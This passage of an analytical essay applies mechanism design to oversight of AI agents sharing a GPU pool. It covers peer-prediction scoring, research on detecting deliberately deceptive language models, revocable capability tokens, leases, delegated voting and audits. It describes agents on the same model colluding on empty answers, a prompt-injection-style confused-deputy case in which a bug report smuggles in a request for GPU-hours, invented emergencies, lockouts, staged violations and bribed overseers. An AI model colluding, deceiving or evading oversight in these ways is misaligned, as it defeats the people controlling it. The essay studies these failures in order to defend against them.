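Bergemann and colleagues prove that the same method can implement any rule whose actions the agents can carry out. Let *δ* be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of any two types, and *M* the most an agent could gain from a lie, not counting its score. Honesty is an equilibrium if the designer multiplies all scores by at least *M/δ*. The proof assumes that each type has different beliefs about the other agents, that the designer knows those beliefs, and that rewards can be as large as needed.

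The model for this result is a theorem by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean (1988). They showed that if bidders' values are correlated, a seller can in theory take all the bidders' profit by making each bidder accept a bet on the others' bids. Economists usually treat the theorem as a benchmark, because the bets can be enormous. Bergemann and colleagues argue that large rewards are less of a problem with AI agents, because increasing a reward need not cost money.

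That is true of rewards in training, but the GPU pool pays in credits. If one type thinks the other agent will report H with probability 0.50 and another type thinks the probability is 0.51, *δ* is only 0.0002, so deterring a lie worth one credit requires multiplying the scores by 5,000. The payment for one of the two reports then varies by 200 credits depending on what the other agent says. An owner with a budget of 100 credits a week could not cover that.

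Mistaken assumptions about agents' beliefs can also make lying profitable. Suppose the designer uses the scores in the table, but 80% of changes are actually sound. An agent that finds no fault now thinks there is an 8/9 chance that the other agent has found none either. It expects a score of about 0.70 from telling the truth and 0.78 from claiming to have found a fault. The mechanism would therefore encourage false alarms, as it would whenever more than five in seven changes are sound.

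If one agent's observation is unrelated to the other's report, every type has the same beliefs and *δ* is zero, so no reward is large enough. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that an agent in this position does at least as well by always giving the same answer.

### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Even when all the assumptions hold, honesty is only one possible equilibrium. In the example with two testers, B's agent could always report L and D's agent could always report H, without either running a test. Neither would gain by changing its report. B's agent would score 1 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest. D's agent would score 1/9 every time.

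In other cases, all the agents can gain by agreeing to give the same answer regardless of what they find. Suppose two agents judge whether code is readable. An agent that finds it readable expects the other to agree with probability 0.8, and an agent that finds it unreadable expects the other to call it readable with probability 0.3. Under the quadratic rule, honest agents average 0.64. If both always say "readable", each scores 0.92, and neither gains by changing its answer. Agents running on the same model might do this without communicating, since they tend to make the same choices.

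The usual remedy is to score agents on several tasks at once. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use this approach to decide which web pages an AI-written summary should rely on. Each page gains a point when it agrees with another page about a claim, and loses a point when its position on one claim matches the other page's position on a different claim. The claims come from the other pages, so a page's own content doesn't determine which claims it is judged on. The method leaves out pages that score too low, so it needs no payments.

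When applied to code reviews, the method does not reward uninformative agreement. Two agents that always say "sound" agree just as often about different changes as about the same one, so they score zero. Suppose half of all changes are sound, and two honest agents are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree 68% of the time about the same change and 50% of the time about different ones, so each scores the difference, 0.18, on average.

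Jiang and colleagues assume that agents' errors are independent given the truth. Two agents on the shared model that always gave identical answers, mistakes included, would average 0.5, far more than the honest pair's 0.18. The designer should therefore score each agent only against agents on other models. Two agents that both reported the opposite of what they found would also earn 0.18, so the method still needs most members to be honest.

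Scoring several tasks also means the designer doesn't have to know the agents' beliefs. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that never rise, on average, when an agent distorts its reports, and that average zero when the reports are unrelated. If the number of tasks is fixed, such rewards require at least four. For yes-or-no reports on four or five tasks, they proved that the only measure that works, apart from changes of scale, is one Yuqing Kong introduced in 2019.

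When there are four tasks, Kong's method splits them into two pairs. A pair scores 0 unless each agent says yes to one task and no to the other. If both do, the pair scores +1 when their answers match and −1 when they are opposite. The reward is the product of the two scores, so an agent that always says yes earns zero. Honesty maximises an agent's expected reward whatever strategy the other agent uses, provided that the tasks are similar and agents treat them all alike. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that lies about only one important change.

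The designer can ask agents to rank changes from best to worst, then reward each agent for every pair of changes it puts in the same order as another agent. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) proved that under a broad class of models of how rankings vary, honest ranking gives an agent the best chance of reaching any given score. This is useful with AI agents because the method works for any agent that prefers higher scores, however much it values each extra point.

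### Peer scoring in language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer scoring on language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely each participant's answer is, so the designer doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs. For each pair of participants *s* and *t*, with answers *Aₛ* and *Aₜ*, participant *s* earns

*log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ)*.

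This is how much seeing *s*'s answer improves the expert's prediction of *t*'s answer. In one example, three participants explain when a legal rule about evidence does not apply. Eve's answer is about a mind-reading specialist. Seeing her answer lowered the expert's log-probability for another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve lost 16.4 points. Her total was −16.7, while the other two participants, Ruth and Grace, had 34.9 and 33.8.

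If the participants and the expert all start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. Qiu and colleagues also proved a version for participants who start with different beliefs, but it requires a large and varied group.

In their main experiment, the researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that was 50.80% accurate. They trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with high peer scores. The expert had only 135 million parameters, and the scoring never used the correct answers.

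| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after peer-score training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

The method recovered half to three-fifths of the loss, which Qiu and colleagues describe as most of it. It did better than training on a judge model's verdicts, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

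Peer scoring worked best when the expert was much weaker than the participants. When a judge model faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, its verdicts were worse than random guesses, but peer scores could still detect deception by models more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies heavily on participants' answers because it can't work out the answer alone, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage. They found the same pattern with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

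The advantage disappeared when the expert was strong. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer scores had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, while the verdicts of a judge that size had a correlation of 0.24. A designer with a capable and trustworthy judge should therefore use it. The correlation between average peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer scores may therefore be more useful for finding bugs than for judging whether code is readable.

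Dishonest majorities are another weakness. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher.

In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues add that an agent gains nothing by reporting information that it knows nobody else has. In the GPU pool, the only agent to notice a hidden fault might therefore get no reward for reporting it. The researchers suggest a large and varied group, so that no agent can be sure it alone knows something, but they describe this as a heuristic and not a robust solution.

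### Coupled rewards

The designer can also use one agent's actions to correct another's. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents know the best action, *θ*, but agent *i* prefers *θ + bᵢ*, where *bᵢ* is its bias. The designer doesn't know either bias, but knows that they have opposite signs and that each determines the other.

Coupled rewards depend on the gap between the two agents' actions. Suppose A's agent and B's agent each set a time limit for half of the automatic tests. Both know that 30 minutes is best, but A's agent prefers 33 and B's prefers 27. Each loses the square of the difference between the limit it sets and the limit it prefers, so without a mechanism they choose 33 and 27.

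Suppose the designer knows only that the biases are equal and opposite. The general formula then reduces to a penalty of

*(1/(2η) − 1/2)(a₂ − a₁)²*

for each agent, where *a₁* and *a₂* are the two limits and *η* is a small positive number that the designer chooses. If *η* is 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 times the squared gap. The only equilibrium is for A's agent to choose 30.3 and B's to choose 29.7. The gap is always *η* times the difference between the biases, so a gap of 0.6 shows that the biases are 6 minutes apart. Since they are equal and opposite, they must be +3 and −3. A smaller *η* brings both limits closer to 30.

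The method fails if the designer is wrong about how the biases are related. Suppose A's agent prefers 33 minutes and B's agent prefers 31. Under the same penalty, they choose 32.1 and 31.9. The two numbers nearly agree, but both are about 2 minutes too high. A designer who still believed the biases were equal and opposite would infer from the 0.2-minute gap that they were +1 and −1.

This limits where coupled rewards are useful. Two owners competing for a fixed number of hours may have opposed biases, but agents running on the same model are more likely to be biased in the same direction. By definition, the designer doesn't know how a misaligned member's goal differs from the designer's own, or how that difference relates to another member's bias. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the rewards when biases are not linked.

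### Markets for beliefs

Prediction markets combine beliefs through trading. In one version, the market always shows a probability, and any trader can change it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the probability it set minus the score of the one it replaced. If the scoring rule is proper, a trader that considers only this trade does best by setting the probability it believes. With the quadratic rule, an agent that moves the market's probability of a broken build from 0.5 to its honest estimate of 0.7 expects to gain 0.08.

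*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a looser version with language models. One copy of a model acts as a market maker and gives a claim, its reasons and a probability. A second copy acts as a trader and tries to move that probability as far as possible by argument. The market maker then gives a new judgment, and the exchange continues until the market maker's last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other or it has given ten judgments.

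The Qwen models improved by 6 to 10 percentage points on average across five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on questions about common misconceptions and between 1 and 2 points on three other sets, but they lost 1 point on questions about justice. Individual models varied widely. Llama 70B gained 17 points on common misconceptions, while two of the five GPT models did worse on four of the five sets.

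These figures compare the market maker's last answer with its first, so part of the gain may come from having more chances to think. Another problem is that the trader succeeds by moving the probability, even if it moves away from the truth. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage deceptive arguments, and they tested only models acting in good faith. In the GPU pool, an agent whose owner wanted a bad change merged would have a reason to argue deceptively. A market that pays after the outcome is known gives better incentives, but it can't settle questions whose answers can never be checked.

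### Reputation

When members meet every day and some of their reports can be checked later, the designer can also rely on reputation. Suppose a lie would earn an agent *g* credits today, and a good reputation is worth *c* credits a day. If others are certain to discover the lie and will never trust the agent again, it does best to be honest when

*g ≤ cδ/(1 − δ)*,

where *δ* is the probability that the agent will still be in the system the next day. If the lie is worth 20 credits and reputation is worth 3 a day, an agent with a 90% chance of staying each day would lose 27 credits by lying. With an 80% chance it would lose only 12, so the lie would pay. It would also pay at 90% if others had only an even chance of discovering it.

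Unlike the simplest form of peer scoring, reputation doesn't require the designer to know what members believe about each other. But it has little effect on an agent that is about to leave, and a misaligned agent can be honest for months so that others will believe one important lie. The system should keep records on owners as well as agents, since an owner could otherwise replace a discredited agent with a new copy.

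Reputation also depends on members noticing who is unreliable. According to Anthropic, agents currently have "no reputation to lose" and "no colleague who remembers them". To test whether agents could detect lies, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

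As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better in all four scenarios. The scouts followed a script, so the experiment measured whether agents can spot a liar, but not whether the threat of losing its reputation would keep a scout honest.

Anthropic also compared the models with a simple rule that ignores the lying scout as soon as two others contradict it. The designer of the GPU pool could build in such a rule so that the system wouldn't depend on how suspicious each agent is. But if the two contradicting agents run on the shared model, they may both be wrong for the same reason, and the rule would exclude the honest agent they contradict. The system should therefore require contradictions from agents on two different models before it discounts a member's reports.

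## Delegate authority so that it can be taken back

The nine agents can't vote on every job in the queue, so suppose the five owners let one of A's agents run the scheduler and assign GPU-hours for a week. Even an agent with a good reputation may abuse its position, so the owners need a way to take the authority back. They have to set this up before they delegate, because the agent may be able to obstruct them afterwards.

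### Terms to settle in advance

The owners should first agree on the scope of the authority, a budget, an end date, whether the holder can pass any of it on, and who can revoke it. The terms for the scheduler might look like this.

| Term | What the owners agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent can read the job queue and assign hours by max-min fairness. It can't change the scheduler's code or the list of members. |
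| Budget | 100 hours a day in total |
| Duration | One week |
| Re-delegation | The agent can let others read the queue, but can't pass on anything else. |
| Revocation | Any two owners can suspend the agent. Four of the five must agree to renew its term. |

Renewing the agent's term takes four owners' votes, so any two owners can end the arrangement by withholding theirs. If the agent instead stayed until four owners voted to remove it, A and one ally could keep it in place indefinitely.

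Two hostile owners could also suspend the agent for no good reason. To remove the incentive, the system can give each owner a quota of 20 hours during a suspension. Under max-min fairness, every owner already gets either at least 20 hours or everything it asked for, so no owner gains usable hours by forcing a suspension.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Most computer systems control access with a list of who can use each resource. When a program makes a request, the system checks whether that program is on the list. This causes trouble when the program is acting for someone else.

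Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case. Tymshare, which rented out computer time, had a compiler with permission to write to the directory that held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permission.

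Capability-based security avoids this by turning each permission into an unforgeable token, called a capability. The token identifies a resource and lets its holder use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and no ordinary user would have a token for the billing file.

Access lists and capabilities are fundamentally different, though engineers sometimes treat them as two ways of recording the same information. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) called this equivalence a myth in *Capability Myths Demolished*, and Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved the difference in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

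AI agents are easy to confuse because they read instructions and data in the same form. Suppose C's agent files a bug report that includes a request for ten extra GPU-hours. The scheduling agent reads the report, mistakes the request for an order and assigns the hours. An access list would not stop it, because that agent is allowed to assign hours. If every request for hours had to carry a token from the owner that benefits, the ten hours would come out of C's entitlement.

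Tokens don't solve the problem when the deputy has to use its judgment. If the owners had let the scheduler agent give priority to urgent jobs, C's agent could have invented an emergency. The hours would then have gone to the wrong job even though every token was valid.

### Revocable forwarders and chains of delegation

A capability works for whoever holds it, but it can still be taken back if a small program, called a revocable forwarder, sits between the holder and the resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the belief that capabilities can't be revoked another myth.

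The owners keep the real token for the scheduler inside the forwarder and give A's agent a token for the forwarder only. The forwarder passes the agent's requests to the scheduler until the owners turn it off with a separate switch that they keep. The agent can't bypass the forwarder because it never had the real token. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier "proofs" that capability systems could not support revocation were wrong because they were based only on how access rights were arranged.

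A forwarder can also narrow what it passes on. It might let through requests to read the queue but block requests to change it, or stop after 20 hours. If a holder gives part of its authority to another agent, it adds a second forwarder with further restrictions. Let *P₀* be the set of actions the owners first allowed, and *Rᵢ* the set that the restrictions at step *i* permit. After *n* hand-overs, the last holder can take only the actions in

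*P₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ*.

No hand-over can enlarge this set, so an attacker who takes over the last agent gets only the narrowest permission in the chain.

Revocation cascades in the same direction. Suppose A's agent lets B's agent manage 20 hours of test jobs, and B's agent lets E's agent watch the test queue. If the owners switch off the first forwarder, all three agents lose access. If B's agent switches off its own forwarder, only E's agent loses access. The cascade can interrupt honest work, so the owners might want to give E's agent a new token directly before they cut off A's agent.

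Budgets need more care than other restrictions. If A's agent has 100 hours and lets each of six helpers assign 20, each grant is smaller than the agent's own budget, but together they allow 120 hours. The system must therefore deduct each grant from the giver's remaining budget. It must also handle simultaneous requests. If 10 hours remain and two agents each request 8, both requests may pass a check before either is recorded. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves the amount before issuing a single-use credential.

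A ban on re-delegation is hard to enforce between agents that can communicate. Even if the agent running the scheduler can't give its token to B's agent, it can use the token to carry out B's requests. The designer can still hold the agent and its owner responsible for everything done with the token.

### Expiry and active revocation

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. An agent that uses *r* GPU-hours an hour can misuse at most *rL* GPU-hours during a lease of *L* hours. At 10 GPU-hours an hour, the limit is 60 GPU-hours for a six-hour lease and 5 for a half-hour lease.

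These limits hold only if someone notices the misuse before the next renewal. If noticing takes *D* hours and the system renews the lease automatically in the meantime, the agent can misuse up to *r(D + L)*. Active revocation cancels the permission before it expires. If the cancellation takes *d* hours to reach the resource, the limit is *r(D + d)*. The table gives the most the agent could misuse if noticing takes two hours and cancellation takes one minute.

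| Lease | Expiry only | With active revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 80 GPU-hours | About 20 |
| Half an hour | 25 GPU-hours | About 20 |

Active revocation reduces the loss greatly under the long lease but only slightly under the short one. In both cases, most of the remaining loss comes from the two hours before anyone notices, so faster detection would help more than shortening the lease further.

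Active revocation can fail if the cancellation never arrives, or if the resource relies on an old record of who has permission. A lease that expires on its own doesn't depend on a message getting through. But short leases make all work depend on the renewal service. If the service breaks down for an hour, every agent on a half-hour lease has to stop. Whoever runs the service can also block everyone else's work by withholding renewals.

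Half-hour leases for nine agents would also need 432 renewals a day. People asked to approve that many requests soon stop reading them. The system should renew routine leases automatically, within limits the owners have agreed, and ask a person only about unusual ones. The owners can revoke a lease when they notice misuse, and rely on expiry for misuse they can't stop in time.

Neither method limits damage that takes only a moment. An agent with permission to delete the repository could do so in the first second of a half-hour lease. The designer should leave permission for such actions out of the lease and grant it once, for one named action, after a separate approval.

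### How much discretion to grant

The owners also have to decide how far the holder can follow its own judgment. A tight limit prevents abuse but stops the holder from acting on what it knows. In the sandbagging model from Bergemann and colleagues, the best cap for a fully capable agent with a known bias *b* is 1 − *b*, if *b* is at most one half.

Suppose the agent running the scheduler also sets aside hours each day for repairing the shared tests. The repairs need between 0 and 100 hours, with every amount equally likely, and only the agent knows how many. It always wants 20 hours more than necessary. The best cap on these hours is 80. The agent reaches the cap whenever the repairs need more than 60 hours. On those days, every amount from 60 to 100 is equally likely, so the best single figure is the midpoint, 80.

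If the designer's loss is the square of the error, the average loss is 400 with no cap and about 293 with a cap of 80. A fixed allocation of 50 hours a day would raise the average loss to about 833 because it makes no use of what the agent knows. Delegating can therefore be worthwhile even if the agent always asks for too much. But if the agent wanted 50 hours too many, the best cap would be 50. The agent would take all 50 every day, and the owners would do no better than with the fixed allocation.

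When the designer doesn't know the bias, the best single cap for fully capable agents is

*1 − √E[b²]*,

where *E[b²]* is the average squared bias, as long as this cap is at least as large as every possible bias. If the agent is equally likely to want 10 or 50 hours too many, its average bias is 30, but the best cap is about 64, not 70. Large errors do more than proportionate harm, so uncertainty about the agent calls for a tighter limit. Bergemann and colleagues treat research on interpreting AI models as one way to reduce this uncertainty.

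Testing agents might let the designer set a different cap for each. Bergemann and colleagues quote similar policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which make a model's release depend on tests of its capabilities. But as the sandbagging results showed, testing helps if more capable agents are less biased and is futile if they are more biased.

The earlier example had two agents with capabilities of 0.6 and 1, and the stronger one was more biased. If the designer is equally likely to face either one, the best common cap is 0.6. That cap doesn't restrict the weaker agent, but it gives the stronger one 0.1 more than the designer would allow if it could tell them apart.

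Bias could also rise with capability and then fall. In that case, Bergemann and colleagues find that the designer should give agents of intermediate capability the same cap and loosen it only for those that prove themselves extremely capable. This policy would be dangerous if the designer were wrong about the most capable agents, because it would give the loosest cap to agents that should have the tightest.

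### Current proposals for AI agents

When an agent contacts an outside service, the service needs to check who sent it and what it is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect for this. These widely used protocols already let a calendar application, for example, read a person's flight bookings from an airline.

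Under the proposal, one token identifies the user and another describes the agent, including its capabilities and limits. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both and sets out what the agent may do. This third token also includes conditions such as an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked the token. A company selling extra GPU time to the pool could check all three tokens before accepting an order from A's agent.

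South and colleagues argue that limits on resources should come before limits on tasks. Ordinary software can enforce a rule that an agent may read one folder but not another, even if someone has tricked the agent. An instruction to avoid "sensitive data" depends on how the model interprets it. As a compromise, they propose that the user write instructions in plain language, a model turn them into exact rules, and the user approve the result.

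The same method can carry limits from one agent to another. In an example from South and colleagues, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of the exact access the request allows, such as reading two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent confirms it. Users may still miss a mistake in a long list of rules, and South and colleagues leave it to future work to test how reliably models translate instructions into rules. If the limits apply to an outside service, the user also has to trust that service to enforce them.

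Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose matching an agent's permissions to what could go wrong. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but for critical tasks it gets access only when needed and only until the task ends, with a person's approval if necessary. They also propose separate rules for which permissions an agent can grant, because an agent that does a job well may be a poor judge of who else can do it. Such an agent could ask an outside verifier to approve the delegation.

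Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens to which each holder can add restrictions, such as read-only access to one folder. They also propose circuit breakers that invalidate tokens along a whole delegation chain if an agent's reputation drops suddenly or monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. These circuit breakers could create a new way to attack an agent, since they warn that members may damage a competitor's reputation with false reports of failure. In the GPU pool, B could use false complaints to trigger the circuit breaker and remove A's agent from the scheduler. The automatic response should therefore be a short suspension, and complaints from one owner should not be enough to trigger it.

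Tomašev and colleagues also find gaps in existing standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, gives an agent full use of a tool or none. Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents assign tasks to each other, accepts a task as complete without checking the work. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign a mandate that limits what an agent can spend, but it has no built-in way to hold a payment until someone verifies the result, or to recover the money afterwards.

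Later projects address some of these gaps. *Provable Authority* checks whether a permission is still valid each time an agent relies on it. *AESP* (2026) implements parts of the framework by Tomašev and colleagues in software, with eight fixed policy checks and a queue for human review. The South and Tomašev papers offer designs and arguments but no evidence that their schemes stop misaligned agents. Still, the most important protections, such as expiry and narrow access to resources, don't rely on the agent's goodwill.

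### Delegated votes and concentrated power

Members can also delegate votes. In liquid democracy, each member either votes directly or lends its vote to another member, who can pass it on. The original member can take the vote back at any time. For example, an agent that knows little about scheduling could lend its vote on decisions about the scheduler to one that knows more.

Germany's Pirate Party used this system on the online platform LiquidFeedback. Members could delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations from August 2010 to November 2013.

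Most voters received no delegations, while 38 held more than 100 at some point, and the distribution became more unequal over time. These "super-voters" could often have decided results alone. But when Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes, 84.9% of results stayed the same. On average, powerful voters reversed a result only about a third as often as they could have.

Delegation also kept the party from rejecting almost everything. As members gained experience, the approval rate in their direct votes fell from 80% to below 50%. With delegated votes included, the rate settled at about 70%, just above the two-thirds that proposals typically needed.

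Kling and colleagues attribute the super-voters' restraint to careful choice of delegates, public voting and the risk of losing delegated votes immediately, but warn that the restraint may not last. The data can't show which of the three mattered. Public voting also lets owners put pressure on each other's agents. If delegations last until someone withdraws them, delegates keep the votes of members who have stopped paying attention, so the nine agents' delegated votes should expire.

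Concentrating votes can reduce accuracy even if every delegate is honest. Suppose five of nine agents judge changes correctly 80% of the time, the other four only guess, and errors are independent. If everyone votes directly, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If all four guessers delegate to the same accurate agent, that agent holds five of the nine votes and decides alone, so the group is right only 80% of the time. If each guesser delegates to a different accurate agent, the group is right about 94% of the time.

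Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proved a general result of this kind in *Liquid Democracy*, for questions with one right answer. Even when members delegate only to someone better informed, no method in which they rely only on local information can guarantee both that delegation sometimes helps and that it never does noticeable harm in large groups. A central method that caps the number of votes a delegate can hold can guarantee both under mild assumptions. In the example, a cap of two votes would force the guessers to choose different delegates.

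*A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) argues that a related critique by Caragiannis and Micha has little or no real-world relevance. The Pirate Party results give this view some support, since delegation rarely changed an outcome. A cap also overrides members' choices and needs someone to enforce it. Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer (2022), in *Characterizing Properties and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy*, proved that no central method can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

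In a group of nine, four delegations give one agent a majority, so the Pirate Party's restraint is not a good reason to do without caps. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) offers a gentler remedy than a strict cap, in which members name several acceptable delegates and the system chooses among them to spread the votes evenly.

A cap on the votes a delegate can hold may not limit its power. If three delegates hold four, four and one of the nine votes, any two form a majority, so the delegate with one vote has as much power as the others. Owner A could also avoid a cap on each agent by spreading borrowed votes among its three agents. The designer should apply the cap to owners and to models, and check which groups of delegates can reach the quorum.

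### When revocation fails

The right to revoke an agent's authority is useless if that agent controls the means of revocation. If the program that switches off the scheduler agent's access runs on the shared GPUs, the scheduler can deny it computing time. If the program's code is in the shared repository, an agent with the right to merge can change it. Anthropic's agents locked each other out of shared work even without such privileges. The program should therefore run on a separate machine with separate credentials, and the resource should apply its revocations without needing the agent's approval.

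The agent holding the authority may also have become indispensable. If replacing the scheduler agent would stop all work for three days, the owners would lose 300 GPU-hours by revoking its authority. The agent could misuse 20 GPU-hours a day for two weeks, 280 in total, and they would still lose less by leaving it in place. If a trained replacement could take over within an hour, they would lose only about 4 GPU-hours by revoking its authority.

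Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents save their work regularly in a standard format, so that another agent can continue it. They also warn that people lose skills they no longer use, and may then be unable to judge an agent's work or take over from it. To prevent this, they recommend occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do more efficiently. The owners could similarly rotate the job of running the scheduler among several agents, so that another agent can always take over.

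Revocation also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as using GPU-hours, sending money or reading private data. The owners can have a third party hold payments until someone has checked the work. For other large or irreversible actions, they can require a delay long enough for two owners to object.

Outsiders may also keep dealing with an agent after it has lost its authority. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for what an agent does if a third party reasonably believes the agent has permission. South and colleagues note that courts have not settled how this applies to AI agents, but describe a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. So if A's agent has been buying extra GPU time from a supplier, the owners may have to pay for orders it places after they revoke its authority, unless they tell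 the supplier. A supplier that checks the agent's delegation token before each sale would learn of the revocation without being told.

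## Set up oversight when the overseer may be biased or bribed

The owners can revoke an agent's authority only if someone notices that the agent has misused it. They might appoint an overseer to audit the nine agents. But overseers have costs and preferences of their own, and the agents may be able to pay them to ignore misuse.

### How often to audit

Suppose an agent gains 10 credits by running a private job on hours meant for the shared project. If the overseer catches it, the agent pays a fine of 40 credits but keeps the 10. If audits catch a fraction *q* of violations, each violation earns the agent

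*10 − 40q*

on average. A self-interested agent therefore complies only if audits catch at least 25% of violations. If the overseer also takes back the gain, the agent expects 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q*, and catching 20% is enough.

Audits miss some violations and sometimes accuse honest agents. Let *a* be the share of jobs the overseer audits, *d* the chance that an audit detects a real violation, and *f* the chance that it reports one that never happened. With a gain of *g* and a fine of *L*, an honest agent expects to lose *afL* on each job, and a violator expects to lose *adL*. Audits deter violations if

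*a(d − f)L ≥ g*.

If audits detect 80% of violations and never make false accusations, the overseer has to audit about 31% of jobs. If audits also wrongly accuse honest agents 10% of the time, the figure rises to about 36%. False alarms weaken deterrence because agents can be fined even when they comply.

Audit errors also hurt honest agents. At the lowest audit rate that deters violations, an honest agent loses an average of *gf*/(*d* − *f*) on each job, or about 1.43 credits. This loss doesn't depend on the size of the fine. Doubling the fine to 80 would halve the number of audits, so honest agents would pay wrongful fines half as often, but each fine would be twice as large. Only more accurate audits reduce their losses.

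Fines may not deter a misaligned agent at all, but audits can still expose it. At these rates, each violation has about a 29% chance of being detected, so an agent that commits ten has about a 97% chance of being caught at least once.

### Why overseers stop looking

An overseer that chooses when to audit will weigh the reward against the cost. Suppose each audit costs it 4 credits, and catching a violation earns it 50. Leaving false alarms aside, an audit with an 80% detection rate pays for itself only if at least 10% of jobs break the rules. If every agent complies, the overseer loses 4 credits on every audit, so it stops auditing and the agents no longer have a reason to comply.

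Economists call this the inspection game. In its equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with agents violating the rule on 10% of jobs and the overseer auditing about 31%. The violation rate makes the overseer indifferent between auditing and not auditing, and the audit rate makes the agents indifferent between violating and complying.

Doubling the fine leaves the violation rate at 10% because the overseer then audits half as often, which is enough to keep the agents indifferent between complying and violating. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this as a paradox that undermines deterrence policy, since neither the penalty nor the gain from crime affects the equilibrium crime rate. The paper uses evolutionary game theory to argue that the dynamics of finite populations resolve the paradox.

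A designer can avoid the problem by not letting the overseer choose how often to audit. A program could select 36% of jobs at random and require a report on each. The overseer might still file reports without looking carefully, so the designer can plant some violations and pay for finding them. If one job in eight contains a planted violation, an audit earns the overseer 5 credits on average and costs 4, even when every agent complies. The planted violations also show how many violations the overseer misses, if it can't tell them from real ones.

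### Paying more for a report than an agent can pay for silence

A diligent overseer may still take a bribe to keep quiet about what it finds. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed this problem in a three-tier organisation, where a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent. Tirole's 1985 working paper of the same title gives the example of a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The employer can't judge the parts in time to base pay on their quality, so it hires an engineer to inspect a sample.

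If secret payments are impossible, the employer can give the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the employer can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly pay the engineer, any penalty for faulty parts lets the two of them gain by underreporting. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the engineer is useless, and the employer wouldn't hire one.

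In the GPU pool, an agent caught breaking the rule would pay up to 40 credits to avoid the fine. In the three-tier model, the overseer must earn more by reporting than the agent can pay for silence, so here it would need more than 40 credits for each report.

A reward that large makes it profitable to stage violations. If the overseer earns 41 credits for a report, it can ask an agent to break the rule, report the agent, and reimburse its 40-credit fine. Together they gain 11 credits, including the 10 from the violation. Staging is profitable whenever the reward is above 30 credits, but a reward below 40 is too small to prevent bribery. If the overseer and agent can freely make secret payments, no reward prevents both bribery and staging.

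Later evidence can solve these problems. Suppose half of all concealed violations eventually come to light, perhaps through a failed test or a whistleblower. When one does, the agent pays the fine and the overseer loses a deposit of 40 credits. On average, silence then saves the agent only 20 credits and costs the overseer 20. If the overseer also earns 5 credits for reporting, it will want at least 25 to stay silent, which is more than the agent would pay. Staging a violation would cost the pair 25 credits. Tirole similarly notes that a principal who can observe something related to the quality of the work can use it to make the supervisor stricter.

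He also argues that long relationships make secret deals easier to enforce. He thinks this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants, move civil servants between posts, and rely on impersonal rules that leave supervisors less discretion. The owners could rotate the overseer for the same reason, although a new overseer would know less about the agents.

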